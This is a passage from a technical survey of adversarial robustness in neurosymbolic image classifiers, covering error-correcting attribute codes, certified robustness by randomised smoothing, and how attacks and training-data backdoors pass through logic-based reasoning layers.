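Chen and Zhao study a concept bottleneck model with a different second stage. In a neural probabilistic circuit, or NPC, a network gives probabilities for several attributes, such as colour, shape and symbol. A probabilistic circuit, which is a structure of sums and products learned from the training labels, stores how likely each class is for each combination of attributes. The system combines the two:

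$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{a}\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(a_k\mid x)\Big)P(y\mid a)$$

Here $a$ is one combination of values for the $K$ attributes. The calculation resembles DeepProbLog's addition of digits, but uses learned probabilities instead of a written rule.

Chen and Zhao prove a limit on how much an attack can change the result. They measure change by the total variation distance, $d$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a sign's class probabilities go from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.2. For a clean picture $x$ and an altered picture $\tilde x$,

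$$d\big(P(Y\mid x),P(Y\mid\tilde x)\big)\;\le\; d\big(P(A\mid x),P(A\mid\tilde x)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}d\big(P(A_k\mid x),P(A_k\mid\tilde x)\big)$$

where $Y$ is the class, $A$ the full combination of attributes and $A_k$ a single attribute. The theorem takes the worst perturbation within the budget for each picture and averages over pictures.

The first inequality holds because the attack cannot alter the circuit, which divides each combination's probability among the classes in fixed shares that add up to 1. If the attack moves 0.2 of the probability from some combinations to others, at most 0.2 can move between classes, and less if the combinations favour the same class. The second inequality holds because the attributes are treated as independent given the picture, which limits the change in a combination to the sum of the changes in its attributes.

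If an attack moves each of three attributes by at most 0.1, the class probabilities therefore move by at most 0.3. The label can still change, because the leading class could lose 0.3 while the runner-up gains 0.3. It is guaranteed to stay the same only if the lead was more than 0.6. If the attack completely changes one attribute, the limit is 1, which allows any outcome. The theorem shows that the circuit does not amplify errors in the attributes, but not that it corrects them.

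### Attribute combinations as an error-correcting code

Chen and Zhao's second system, RNPC, does try to correct them. It uses the same network and circuit as NPC but combines them in a way that works like an error-correcting code. Such a code protects a message by using only strings of symbols that differ from one another in many places. If one symbol arrives wrong, the receiver picks the nearest valid string.

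In RNPC, the combinations of attributes that commonly occur in the training data serve as the valid strings. The distance between two combinations is the number of attributes in which they differ. If $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between combinations that belong to different classes, the system can tolerate

$$r=\Big\lfloor\frac{d_{\min}-1}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

wrong attributes, where the brackets mean rounding down. RNPC credits a class with the probability of its own combinations and of any uncommon combination within $r$ changes of them.

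Suppose there are only two signs, a red circle with a slash and a blue square with an arrow. They differ in all three attributes, so $d_{\min}=3$ and $r=1$. An attack on the first sign makes the network give blue a probability of 0.9 and red 0.1, but leaves the circle and the slash at 0.9 each. The most probable combination is now a blue circle with a slash, with probability $0.9\times0.9\times0.9=0.729$.

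NPC runs into trouble here, because almost three-quarters of the probability lies on a combination that no real sign has. The circuit has learned nothing useful about this combination and may favour either sign. RNPC adds up the combinations with at least two of the first sign's attributes:

| Combination | Probability | RNPC credits |
|---|---|---|
| Red, circle, slash | 0.081 | Red circle with slash |
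| Blue, circle, slash | 0.729 | Red circle with slash |
| Red, square, slash | 0.009 | Red circle with slash |
| Red, circle, arrow | 0.009 | Red circle with slash |
| The other four combinations | 0.172 | Blue square with arrow |

RNPC gives the first sign 82.8%, so the label stays correct under the attack. If the attacker also changes the shape to "square", the figures swap and RNPC gives 82.8% to the wrong sign.

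The benefit depends on how far apart the classes are. Speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 differ only in their text, so their distance is 1 and the radius is 0. The full set of German road signs has this problem under Chen and Zhao's four attributes, and everyday categories such as dog breeds probably would too. Chen and Zhao suggest increasing the distance by adding attributes or repeating existing ones. Repetition would give little protection against a white-box attack, though, because an attacker who changes the text prediction changes every copy of it.

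### Results on digits, faces and road signs

Chen and Zhao restricted which combinations could appear in their datasets so that the classes would be far enough apart. In their five-digit addition task, the network is given pictures of five handwritten digits and must output their sum. The dataset uses only ten of the 100,000 possible sequences, and any two of these ten differ in all five positions, so the radius is 2. Reading any one digit correctly is enough to identify the sequence and so the sum, which makes the task much more forgiving than real addition.

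The attacker changed the prediction for one digit at a time, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.11, or 28/255. Accuracy on the attacked digit fell almost to zero. NPC's accuracy on the sum fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. Both were more than 99% accurate on clean pictures. When the attacker attacked two digits, RNPC was 37 points ahead of the best alternative, but its lead tended to shrink once the number of attacked digits exceeded the radius.

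Chen and Zhao also tried other values for the radius, and 2 worked best, as the formula predicts. With a radius of 5, every combination lies within reach of every class, so RNPC gives the same answer whatever the picture shows. It was right 29.9% of the time with or without an attack. By the theorem's measure, this version is perfectly robust, because no attack changes its output. A low limit on how much an attack can change the output is therefore of little use unless the model is also accurate without an attack.

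On computer-generated faces with eight attributes, RNPC did no better than NPC, and both were robust to attack. Both beat a standard concept bottleneck model on the faces and the digits.

The attacks in these experiments targeted only the attribute predictions and aimed for any wrong value. With a radius of 1, an attacker who wanted a wrong class could instead pick the nearest other class and push two attributes towards its values. Splitting the budget over two attributes is harder than attacking one, but both changes would favour the same wrong class. Robust accuracy against such an attacker could be well below the published figures.

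For road signs, Chen and Zhao merged classes until any two remaining classes differed in at least three attributes. All eight speed limits became one class, so the system no longer had to tell 30 from 80. Even so, the advantage of both circuits over the other models faded as the attack budget grew, and RNPC did about as well as NPC.

The reason was that an attack on one attribute changed the others. In this dataset, every diamond-shaped sign is white, so a network may partly rely on the shape to decide the colour. A perturbation that hides the diamond then also disturbs the colour prediction. Chen and Zhao call this attack propagation. When they attacked any single attribute at a budget of 0.11, accuracy on the others fell sharply. A code with a radius of 1 can correct only one error, so it could not correct the several errors that a single attack produced.

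With everyday objects, it may be hard to prevent an attack on one attribute from affecting others. Their attributes go together, which makes commonsense knowledge useful but also means that a network trained on ordinary pictures can learn to infer one attribute from another. In pictures of digits, each attribute occupies its own region, so an attack on one is less likely to affect the rest.

Adversarial training reduced the problem. Chen and Zhao attacked one randomly chosen attribute at a time while training the network to predict all of them correctly. Attacks on one attribute then did much less damage to the others. Both circuits also outperformed the other models at every budget tested, though only the circuits seem to have had this extra training.

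## Mathematical guarantees for vision networks with a reasoning layer

Like nearly all the accuracies under attack reported so far, RNPC's results depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Certified robustness is a stronger claim because it requires a proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes the output. For a system with a reasoning layer, the proof can take two steps. The first finds how far an attack within the budget can move each output of the perception network. The second finds the worst answer the reasoning layer can give while its inputs stay within those limits. The bound for neural probabilistic circuits covers only the second step, and KEMLP's theorem concerns average accuracy, not individual pictures.

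### Randomised smoothing

It is hard to prove much about a deep network directly, because each layer can amplify a small change in the layer before. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by running the network on thousands of noisy copies of the picture and returning the most common label. Each copy has different random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

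An attacker who changes the picture also shifts every noisy copy, but only slightly compared with the noise. Most copies of the altered picture could equally well have come from the original, so the two sets of copies must get similar labels. Suppose the network labels a share $g$ of the original's copies "stop sign", and the attacker's change has an $\ell_2$ length of $r$. Whatever the network, the share for the altered picture, $g'$, satisfies

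$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(g)-r/\sigma\big)\;\le\;g'\;\le\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(g)+r/\sigma\big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed number lies below $z$ standard deviations from its mean, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability back into $z$. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the two most common labels, the label cannot change within a radius of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

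With $\sigma=0.25$ and shares of 90% and 10%, $\Phi^{-1}$ gives 1.28 and $-1.28$, so the radius is $0.125\times2.56$, or 0.32. For a 32-by-32-pixel image of a road sign, this radius allows a change of about 1.5/255 to all 3,072 values, or larger changes to fewer of them. An $\ell_\infty$ attack at 8/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, more than five times the radius.

Nobody can calculate the shares exactly, so the program estimates them. Zhang and colleagues' CARE uses one batch of noisy copies to pick the likely label and a second batch of 10,000 or 100,000 to find a lower limit on that label's share with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is not above one half, the system gives no answer. Even with 100,000 copies, the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$, because the limit is 99.993% when every copy gets the same label. More noise increases this maximum radius but makes the pictures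 harder to recognise. In CARE's tests on animal photographs, a plain smoothed network correctly labelled 84.0% of unaltered pictures with $\sigma=0.25$ and 59.6% with $\sigma=1$.

### The worst case for two detectors and one rule

Suppose a main network gives a probability $s$ that a picture shows a stop sign, and a second detector gives a probability $q$ that it contains the word STOP. The rule is "if it has the word STOP, it is a stop sign", with a weight of 3. Of the four combinations of answers, only "STOP, but not a stop sign" breaks the rule, so the reasoning layer divides its probability by about 20. After rescaling, the probability of a stop sign is

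$$P=\frac{s}{s+(1-s)(1-0.95\,q)}$$

Both detectors use smoothing with $\sigma=0.25$, and the attacker's change has a length of at most 0.25. The term $r/\sigma$ is then 1, and the smoothing formula gives these ranges:

| Output | Unaltered picture | Range under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Main network: stop sign | 0.70 | 0.317 to 0.936 |
| Second detector: STOP | 0.98 | 0.854 to 0.999 |
| Reasoning layer: stop sign | 0.97 | 0.711 to 0.997 |

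$P$ rises whenever $s$ or $q$ rises, so it is lowest when both are at their minimums. The main network alone could fall to 31.7% and give the wrong answer, but the full system cannot go below 71.1%. This calculation does not assume that the detectors fail independently, because it allows both to reach their worst values together. The true worst case may be better if no single perturbation can cause that.

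The rule can also remove a guarantee. Suppose both detectors give their answers a probability of 10% on a speed-limit sign. An attack of the same size can raise each probability to 38.9%. The main network alone would still correctly reject "stop sign", but the reasoning layer's upper limit is 50.3%, which is above 50%, so the guarantee fails.

### The Sensing-Reasoning Pipeline

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2022), Yang, Zhao and colleagues extended this kind of proof to Markov logic networks with many rules. They first posted their system, the Sensing-Reasoning Pipeline, in 2020.

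With many rules, the worst case is no longer obvious, because a higher detector output may support the right answer through one rule and undermine it through another. Computing even a single answer requires a sum over every combination of outputs. Yang, Zhao and colleagues prove that checking robustness is at least as hard as computing that sum. If a program could quickly decide whether a small change in the weights moves the answer by less than a given amount, then by running it with many different amounts we could find how far the answer moves, and from that work out the answer itself. Computing the answer is #P-hard in general, which puts it among counting problems with no known fast method. A fast way to certify every Markov logic network is therefore very unlikely to exist, though small or simply structured networks can still be manageable.

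The certificate assumes that some other program can compute the sums. Let $Z_1$ be the total weight of the combinations in which the answer is yes, and $Z_2$ the total weight of all combinations, so that $P=Z_1/Z_2$. Both depend on the same detector outputs, which makes the lowest ratio hard to find. The method therefore bounds them separately:

$$\ln P\;\ge\;\min_{\epsilon}\Big[\ln Z_1(\epsilon)+\sum_i\lambda_i\epsilon_i\Big]-\max_{\epsilon'}\Big[\ln Z_2(\epsilon')+\sum_i\lambda_i\epsilon'_i\Big]$$

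Here $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon'_i$ are changes in detector $i$, and each $\lambda_i$ is a freely chosen number. The two changes are actually the same, so the added terms cancel. In the separate calculations, these terms penalize using different changes for the same detector in $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. When every $\lambda_i$ is at least 0 or at most $-1$, each bracket always rises or always falls with each change, so the extremes lie at the ends of the ranges. The program needs to check only those ends, and it searches for the $\lambda_i$ that give the tightest bound.

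In the stop-sign example, if we measure changes in log-odds and set both $\lambda_i$ to 0, the lower bound on $P$ is almost zero. Setting both to $-1$ raises it to 61%, which is below the exact 71% but still enough to certify the label.

The main experiment used the same 12 kinds of German road sign as KEMLP, with 13 attribute detectors. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures whose correct label is guaranteed to keep a probability above 50%. The table gives the best result from three noise levels.

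| Largest change ($\ell_2$) | Smoothing alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.25 | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| 0.50 | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| 1.00 | 61.7% | 62.5% |

The rules help, but the gain shrinks from five points to less than one as the attack grows. Certification took 5.39 seconds per picture.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues put more emphasis on cases where the designer chose too little noise. With $\sigma=0.12$ and a change of 1.00, smoothing alone certified no pictures, while the system with rules certified 24.2%. That figure is hard to explain because, by the smoothing formula, even if a detector gave the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies, its probability of giving that answer could fall below 0.001% after a change of this size. If every detector's probability can change that much, the attacker could make them all match a different sign, and the rules would support the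 wrong answer. The paper's main text does not explain why the guarantee should still hold for these pictures, so the table is a safer guide to what the rules add.

### CARE and a learned reasoning layer

CARE, the system with the fur detector and the rule about pandas, has too many outputs for exact reasoning. In a test on 50 kinds of animal, it combined 163 yes-or-no statements through 1,590 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a graph neural network to approximate the answer. Each statement is a node, and edges join statements that appear in the same rule, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of edges.

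Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the graph network learns to approximate the probabilities that the weighted rules imply, treating the statements as independent to keep the calculation manageable. In the second, the program adjusts the rule weights to fit the graph network's outputs. The first step also trains the graph network to match the correct labels, so the network is partly an approximation of logical reasoning and partly another classifier that learns from the detectors' outputs.

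The approximation does not invalidate the guarantee, because CARE applies smoothing to the whole system. It adds noise to the image, runs the detectors and the graph network, records the final label, and repeats this thousands of times. The radius formula holds for any classifier, however poorly the graph network approximates the rules. But the guarantee covers only the stability of the label, not whether the label satisfies the rules or matches the one exact reasoning would have given.

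The Word50 test has unusually good rules. Each picture shows one of 50 known five-letter words, with every letter distorted and set on a cluttered background. The main network names the word, and five detectors each name one letter. There are 250 rules from words to letters, for example, that DREAM starts with D. Another 800 rules go from letters to words, because any three letters in their positions identify the word. Any two words therefore differ in at least three places, so the list works as an error-correcting code, like the attribute combinations in RNPC.

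The table gives certified accuracy on 500 pictures, using the best of three noise levels at each radius. SWEEN combines six networks. MultiTask is a single network that learns to name both the word and the letters, without rules. SmoothAdv adds adversarial training to smoothing.

| Radius ($\ell_2$) | Plain smoothing | SWEEN | MultiTask | SmoothAdv | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 48.6% | 51.4% | 55.6% | 59.0% | 97.2% |
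| 0.1 | 38.0% | 44.6% | 43.0% | 53.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.2 | 26.4% | 36.6% | 34.2% | 45.2% | 92.6% |
| 0.3 | 17.6% | 28.4% | 25.6% | 38.0% | 89.4% |
| 0.4 | 13.0% | 22.0% | 17.4% | 29.0% | 81.8% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 16.6% | 11.8% | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| 0.6 | 4.6% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 17.6% | 64.4% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 7.6% | 4.2% | 11.8% | 55.2% |
| 0.8 | 2.2% | 4.8% | 2.8% | 8.4% | 44.0% |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 3.8% | 1.8% | 5.4% | 36.6% |
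| 1.0 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| 1.1 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 24.0% |
| 1.2 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 18.0% |

A fifth baseline never did better than SmoothAdv. CARE's figures come from the best of three ways of training its main network, but that choice makes only a small difference.

Much of CARE's lead is already present at radius 0, where there is no attack. The baselines struggle to name whole words, while a plain smoothed letter network identifies 72% of letters correctly. If its errors were independent, it would read at least three of the five letters correctly in 86% of words, so a program that looked up the closest word on the list would probably do well too. Knowledge of spelling clearly helps here, but the result doesn't show that CARE needs its more elaborate reasoning.

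At the highest noise level and a change of 1.2, CARE was right on 63.2% of pictures when Zhang and colleagues attacked only its main network, and was guaranteed to be right on 18.0%. Its accuracy against the best possible attack lies between these figures, because a certificate gives a lower bound on that accuracy and an ordinary attack gives an upper bound.

On animal photographs, CARE reached 61.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0, compared with 36.0% for the best baseline. Each picture has 150,528 values, so a change of that size spread evenly across them alters each by only about 1.3/255. One version of CARE improved from 29.2% certified accuracy with 10 attribute detectors to 49.0% with 50 and 61.0% with all of them. Enlarging an ordinary ensemble from 3 networks to 30, at a lower noise level, added only one or two percentage points.

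Zhang and colleagues also made the comparison that KEMLP lacked, keeping the same detectors but removing the rules. They replaced the graph network with a linear classifier that used all the detectors' outputs. With $\sigma=0.25$, this version was right on 79.8% of unaltered pictures, compared with 96.6% for CARE. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the rules add. The main network alone was right on 84.0%, and a well-trained linear classifier could have matched that by ignoring the other detectors. The linear version's certified accuracies are also identical to MultiTask's at every radius, which suggests an error in one of the two tables.

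The dataset also lists attributes for each kind of animal, not for each picture. A "tail" detector therefore learns to separate animals listed as having tails from the rest, whether or not a tail is visible. Each of the 85 attribute detectors divides the 50 animals into two groups, and the ensemble members of Philippon and Gagné do much the same without any everyday knowledge. A fair test of the rules would compare CARE with a system that uses 85 arbitrary divisions.

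On the road signs, where a plain network already does well, CARE's certified accuracy was never more than 1.4 points above the best baseline. Smoothing so many networks also takes a lot of computation. For each animal picture, the program runs 10,000 noisy copies through the main network and at least 85 others, for a total of about 860,000 runs.

### Guaranteed sets of labels and proofs without sampling

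*COLEP* (2024) replaces a single guaranteed label with a set of labels that should contain the right one. It builds on conformal prediction, which uses extra labelled pictures to decide how many labels to include. For example, if the system gives the correct label a probability of at least 12% on 90% of those pictures, the simplest version returns every label that reaches 12% on a new picture. If the new pictures are like the old ones, the set will contain the correct label about 90% of the time.

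An attack breaks that condition. Suppose an altered picture gets 55% for a speed limit of 30, 38% for a speed limit of 80 and 5% for a stop sign. The ordinary set contains only the two speed limits. If the attack could have moved each probability by up to 10 points, "stop sign" might have had 15% before the attack, so a robust set must include it. *COLEP* builds such a set from upper and lower bounds on the probabilities after reasoning, using a more elaborate score than a simple cut-off.

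Its reasoning layer consists of probabilistic circuits, the same kind of structure that stores class probabilities in NPC. A single pass through a circuit gives the exact answer, so the system needs neither CARE's learned approximation nor a separate program to compute the sums. The computation can still be hard, because some sets of rules need an enormous circuit. The guarantee holds on average over many pictures, not for each one, and a system could satisfy it by listing every label. The size of the label sets therefore matters as much as how often they contain the right answer.

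Manginas and colleagues, in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), use ranges of possible values instead of random noise. They track these ranges through the perception network and then through the reasoning layer. For example, if two inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.1 and 0.3, a neuron that computes twice the first minus the second must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The result is certain, without the 0.1% chance of error from sampling, and the system runs each picture only once at test time. But the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, until the method can no longer certify pictures that are in fact safe.

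Manginas and colleagues also find that exact verification is intractable in general, and they accept looser bounds to gain speed. They report that their method scales much better than exact solvers on handwritten-digit addition, and they use it to check a safety property in a driving task. Both tasks have exact rules, and neither requires the system to judge whether an everyday scene is plausible.

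### Attacks and errors outside the guarantee

Every radius in these image experiments measures the $\ell_2$ length of the change, and visible attacks usually make much larger changes. Changing each colour value in a 5-by-5-pixel patch by 0.5 gives a length of 4.3, more than four times the largest change in the Sensing-Reasoning Pipeline's road-sign tests. Even brightening a whole sign by 13/255, which a person would hardly notice, gives a length of about 2.8. A sticker or lighting change this large is therefore outside the guarantee, even if the system resists it.

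The proofs also do not establish whether the rules are correct. If a sign warning of a junction ahead contained the word STOP, the rule in the two-detector example would label it a stop sign, and the certificate might show that no small attack could change that mistake. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, so it would fall if the test pictures included enough of these signs. A system in use has no correct label to compare with, so it can only guarantee that a small attack did not change its answer.

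Stricter rules give stronger guarantees. Words have fixed spellings and stop signs have eight sides, but everyday rules have exceptions, so a sensible designer would give them lower weights. If the rule about the word STOP had a weight of 0.5 instead of 3, a combination that broke it would be only 1.6 times less probable. The worst case in the two-detector example would fall from 71% to 41%, and the system could no longer certify the label.

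## How attacks on perception pass through the reasoning layer

In the two-detector example, adding a true rule about the word STOP removed a guarantee that the main network had on its own. Correct rules can also make an attack more damaging, because a reasoning layer changes some outputs to fit others. If the attacked output is more confident than a correct one, the layer may change the correct output to fit it.

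### A correct rule that spreads an error

*Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2020) gives a small example. Two images each show a handwritten digit from 1 to 4, and the system has a rule that the digits must add up to 5. The true digits are 1 and 4. For the first image, the network gives 1 a probability of 0.9 and 2 a probability of 0.1. The second image is almost unreadable, so 4 gets 0.251 and each of the other digits gets about 0.2497.

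Without the rule, the system takes the most probable digit for each image and answers (1, 4). With the rule, it multiplies the probabilities for each pair, discards every pair that does not add up to 5, and rescales the rest. The rule helps here by raising the probability of (1, 4) from 22.6% to 90.0%.

An attacker now alters only the first image, so that the network gives 1 a probability of 0.1 and 2 a probability of 0.9. The table shows the only three pairs that satisfy the rule and have a nonzero probability.

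| Pair | Before attack, no rule | Before attack, with rule | After attack, no rule | After attack, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 22.6% | 90.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| (2, 3) | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| (2, 4) | 2.5% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |

The system without the rule outputs (2, 4), which still has the second digit right, while the system with the rule outputs (2, 3), which has both digits wrong, with the same confidence it had in the right answer. The rule also makes the error harder to catch, because a program that only checked the sum afterwards would reject (2, 4), which adds up to 6 instead of 5, but accept (2, 3).

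The example depends on the second digit being hard to read. After the attack, 2 is nine times as probable as 1 in the first image, so (1, 4) can win only if 4 is more than nine times as probable as 3 in the second. If the other three digits share the remaining probability equally, 4 needs more than 75%. With a clear 4 at 97%, the system would answer (1, 4) with a probability of about 92%, and the rule would have corrected the error caused by the attack. But attackers can often make a network very confident in a wrong answer. If they raised the false 2 to 99%, (1, 4) would win only if the network gave the 4 a probability above 97%.

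The rule in the example is also a hard constraint, so it gives (2, 4) a probability of zero however strong the evidence for the 4. A soft rule only makes that pair less probable. Suppose the network gives 4 a probability of one half and each of the other digits one sixth. After the attack, the hard constraint would still produce (2, 3), but a soft rule with a weight of 0.5 would leave (2, 4) ahead and keep one digit correct. In Teso's numbers, 4 leads 3 by so little that almost any soft rule would do the same harm as the hard one. Softer rules also correct fewer errors, so a designer cannot simply lower all the weights.

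Teso calculated these probabilities by hand and did not attack a real network, but the same thing could happen with a photograph. Suppose a system has the rule that boats float on water, and an attack makes it mistake a train for a boat. If fog hides the tracks, the system may also report water under the train.

Teso concludes that making one network robust is not enough, because fooling any network can change outputs that depend on the others. Even if every network is hard to fool, an attack that succeeds against one will still spread, so designers have to make the whole system robust. Knowing the rules might also help an attacker choose what to alter. In the digit example, the attacker changed the reading of the second image without altering it. Teso suggests training the system to keep the probabilities of different answers far apart, but expects this to take a lot of computation.

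### Backdoors that the rules allow

A backdoor attacker starts by altering the training data, unlike Teso's attacker, who alters a picture after training. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* tests whether DeepProbLog, which passes a network's outputs to a logic program, resists backdoors better than an ordinary network. The two models in each comparison had the same image-processing layers and training data, and differed only in the last step, where one used a logic program and the other used learned layers.

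The attacker supplies some of the training data, adding a trigger to 10% of the pictures and changing the labels of the final answers. They cannot change the rules or the training procedure. The researchers used four kinds of trigger: a small patch, a slight warping of the whole picture, a faint pattern in its frequencies, and a reflection like one in a window. Each attack aimed either for one particular answer or for any wrong answer, which makes eight settings. The four tasks were:

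- adding a number to a handwritten digit, with the number given to the system separately from the picture;
- multiplying a digit by such a number;
- naming an item of clothing that must suit the same season as a second, given item and be worn on a different part of the body;
- choosing driving actions from 21 yes-or-no facts about a traffic scene.

The attack success rate counts only pictures that the model got right before the attacker added the trigger. These are the results for the reflection trigger when the attacker wanted one particular answer:

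| Task and attacker's target | Reachability | Success, ordinary network | Success, DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: 9 | 10.5% | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Multiplication: 0 | 100% | 92.7% | 91.3% |
| Multiplication: 24 | 10.2% | 89.6% | 8.8% |
| Multiplication: 13 | 0% | 89.4% | 0.0% |
| Clothing: bag | 81.2% | 98.9% | 80.2% |
| Clothing: ankle boot | 56.6% | 98.1% | 55.3% |
| Driving: stop | 100% | 93.6% | 93.1% |
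| Driving: forward and stop together | 0% | 93.9% | 0.0% |

Reachability is the largest share of cases in which a fixed trigger could produce the target under the rules. For a target $y_t$, it is

$$\mathcal{R}(y_t)=\max_z\sum_c \pi(c)\,\mathbb{1}[K(z,c)=y_t]$$

where $z$ is what the network reads in the picture, $c$ is the given number or item, $\pi(c)$ is how often $c$ occurs, and $K$ is the logic program. If the trigger makes the network read a 6, for instance, the product is 24 only when the given number is 4, which happens about one time in ten. Reading a 0 makes every product 0. No two digits multiply to 13, so no reading can produce it. Bags go with everything except another bag, and about 18% of the given items in the test were bags, which leaves about 82%.

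The attack's success rates against DeepProbLog in the table stay just below these limits. This protection came from the program alone, because the network had learned the trigger. Pictures with the trigger formed their own cluster among the network's internal features even when the attacker had altered only 1% of the training data.

Much of this protection comes from the given number or item, which the attacker cannot change. In the driving task, every fact comes from the picture, so the rules can block only actions that contradict each other. Ruling out "forward and stop together" does little to limit an attacker who can still produce "forward" alone. The rules also allow an output with no actions at all, which never occurs in the original driving data, and the patch trigger produced it 99.3% of the time. A defence that applies commonsense rules to an ordinary photograph has the same limitation,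 because the objects and their surroundings are all in the picture.

The limit also applies only to an attacker whose trigger always has the same effect. A test-time attacker who knows the given number can make a different perturbation for each case. To get a sum of 9, they make the digit look like a 7 when the number is 2 and like a 4 when it is 5. Every given number has a digit that produces the target sum, so the rule that limits the backdoor to about 10% would not limit this attacker.

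The rules helped much less when any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. With the reflection trigger, such attacks on DeepProbLog succeeded 83.2% of the time on addition (82.0% for the ordinary network), 81.5% on driving (83.2%) and 76.3% on clothing (97.6%). The attacker relabelled each altered training picture with the next answer in the list, so a sum of 13 became 14. DeepProbLog could learn this without breaking any rule of addition, by reading each digit as one higher.

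Multiplication was an exception, with a success rate of 12.7% for DeepProbLog and 91.2% for the ordinary network. The researchers attribute this to the large number of possible answers, which makes it harder to learn a false pattern that satisfies the rules. For example, if the attacker relabels 5 times 8 as 41, no digit times 8 gives 41. But an attacker who knew the rule could relabel it as 48, which is 6 times 8, and so teach the network to read each digit as one higher in multiplication too. The experiments did not test labels chosen this way.

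### Test-time attacks on hybrid and neural models

In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) tested hybrids on altered inputs instead of altered training data. They built the hybrids with Scallop, which keeps only the $k$ most probable derivations of each answer, and compared them with neural models with the same basic design. The white-box attacks used gradients from the entire system, including the symbolic program. This is a more direct test than KEMLP's, where the attacker had gradients only from the main network.

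The researchers report the share of clean accuracy lost to each attack. The table converts these shares to accuracy under attack, using the hybrids with $k=3$. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets were 0.03 (about 8/255) for the digits, CIFAR-10 and Pathfinder, 0.007 for the leaves, and 0.001 for the sound recordings.

| Task | Neural, clean | Neural, attacked | Hybrid, clean | Hybrid, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
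| Sum of two digits | 98.4% | 90.5% | 98.6% | 94.2% |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3% | 0.3% | 96.3% | 86.3% |
| How many of five digits are 3 or 4 | 97.5% | 66.9% | 98.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, using 11 everyday concepts | 77.2% | 2.2% | 71.3% | 4.1% |
| Leaves, using shape, margin and texture | 86.3% | 34.5% | 81.8% | 24.1% |
| Pathfinder, tracing a path between dots | 72.6% | 20.8% | 73.4% | 0.7% |
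| Spoken words, using speech sounds | 86.2% | 29.0% | 84.8% | 11.1% |

The hybrids did better on the three arithmetic tasks. Five-digit sums are an unfair comparison because the neural model never learned to add five digits properly. Counting is a fairer one because both models were about equally accurate on clean images. The neural model had to learn counting from examples, and Richards and colleagues suggest that such learned operations become more vulnerable as the number of images grows.

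The program does not seem to have corrected any misread digits. If each digit is read correctly under attack 97% of the time, all the digits should be read correctly 94% of the time for two images, 91% for three and 86% for five. The hybrid's measured accuracies on the sums were 94.2%, 91.3% and 86.3%. So its advantage over the neural model comes from exact arithmetic, which gives the attacker no second learned component to exploit. The attack budget was also small for handwritten digits, less than a third of the one Chen and Zhao used.

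CIFAR-10 is the closest of these tasks to the commonsense proposal. The network predicted concepts such as "is an animal", "has wheels" and "has wings", and a table of everyday facts mapped these concepts to a class. Under attack, the hybrid with $k=3$ did slightly better than the neural model, but both were almost always wrong. None of the models had adversarial training.

The choice of concepts made attacks easier. Richards and colleagues selected the fewest concepts that would separate the ten classes, so many pairs of classes differ in only one. For example, only antlers distinguish a deer from a horse, and only retractable claws distinguish a cat from a dog. If the network gets that one concept wrong, the result matches the other class and the error can't be detected. Even RNPC's error-correcting code could not fix it.

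On leaves and spoken words, the hybrids lost more accuracy than the neural models at every value of $k$ tested. A leaf's shape, margin and texture are all visible in its picture, so concepts missing from the picture cannot fully explain the loss on leaves. The leaf models had only 40 pictures of each class, which may have made the hybrid's attribute predictions easy to disturb. Changing $k$ at test time made almost no difference on any task where the researchers tried it, but on Pathfinder they found a specific fault in what the hybrid had learned.

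### Right answers from wrongly learned concepts

In Pathfinder, the network is supposed to mark where the dots are and which neighbouring pixels are connected, and the program then looks for a path. When Richards and colleagues plotted the network's outputs, they found that it had marked nearly the same circuit in every picture and switched a single dot on or off to give the answer. The hybrid was as accurate as the neural model on clean pictures, even though the dots and paths it marked barely corresponded to those in the image.

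Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The training labels indicate only whether to stop or go. The network can learn to turn on its "red light" output for pedestrians as well, and the car will still stop every time because the rule requires stopping for either.

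The error matters when the rules change. Suppose the car now has an emergency rule that lets it go through a red light if there are no pedestrians. With a pedestrian in the road, the network outputs "red light" and no pedestrian, because the output called "pedestrian" does not detect pedestrians. The car reasons validly from these outputs and drives on.

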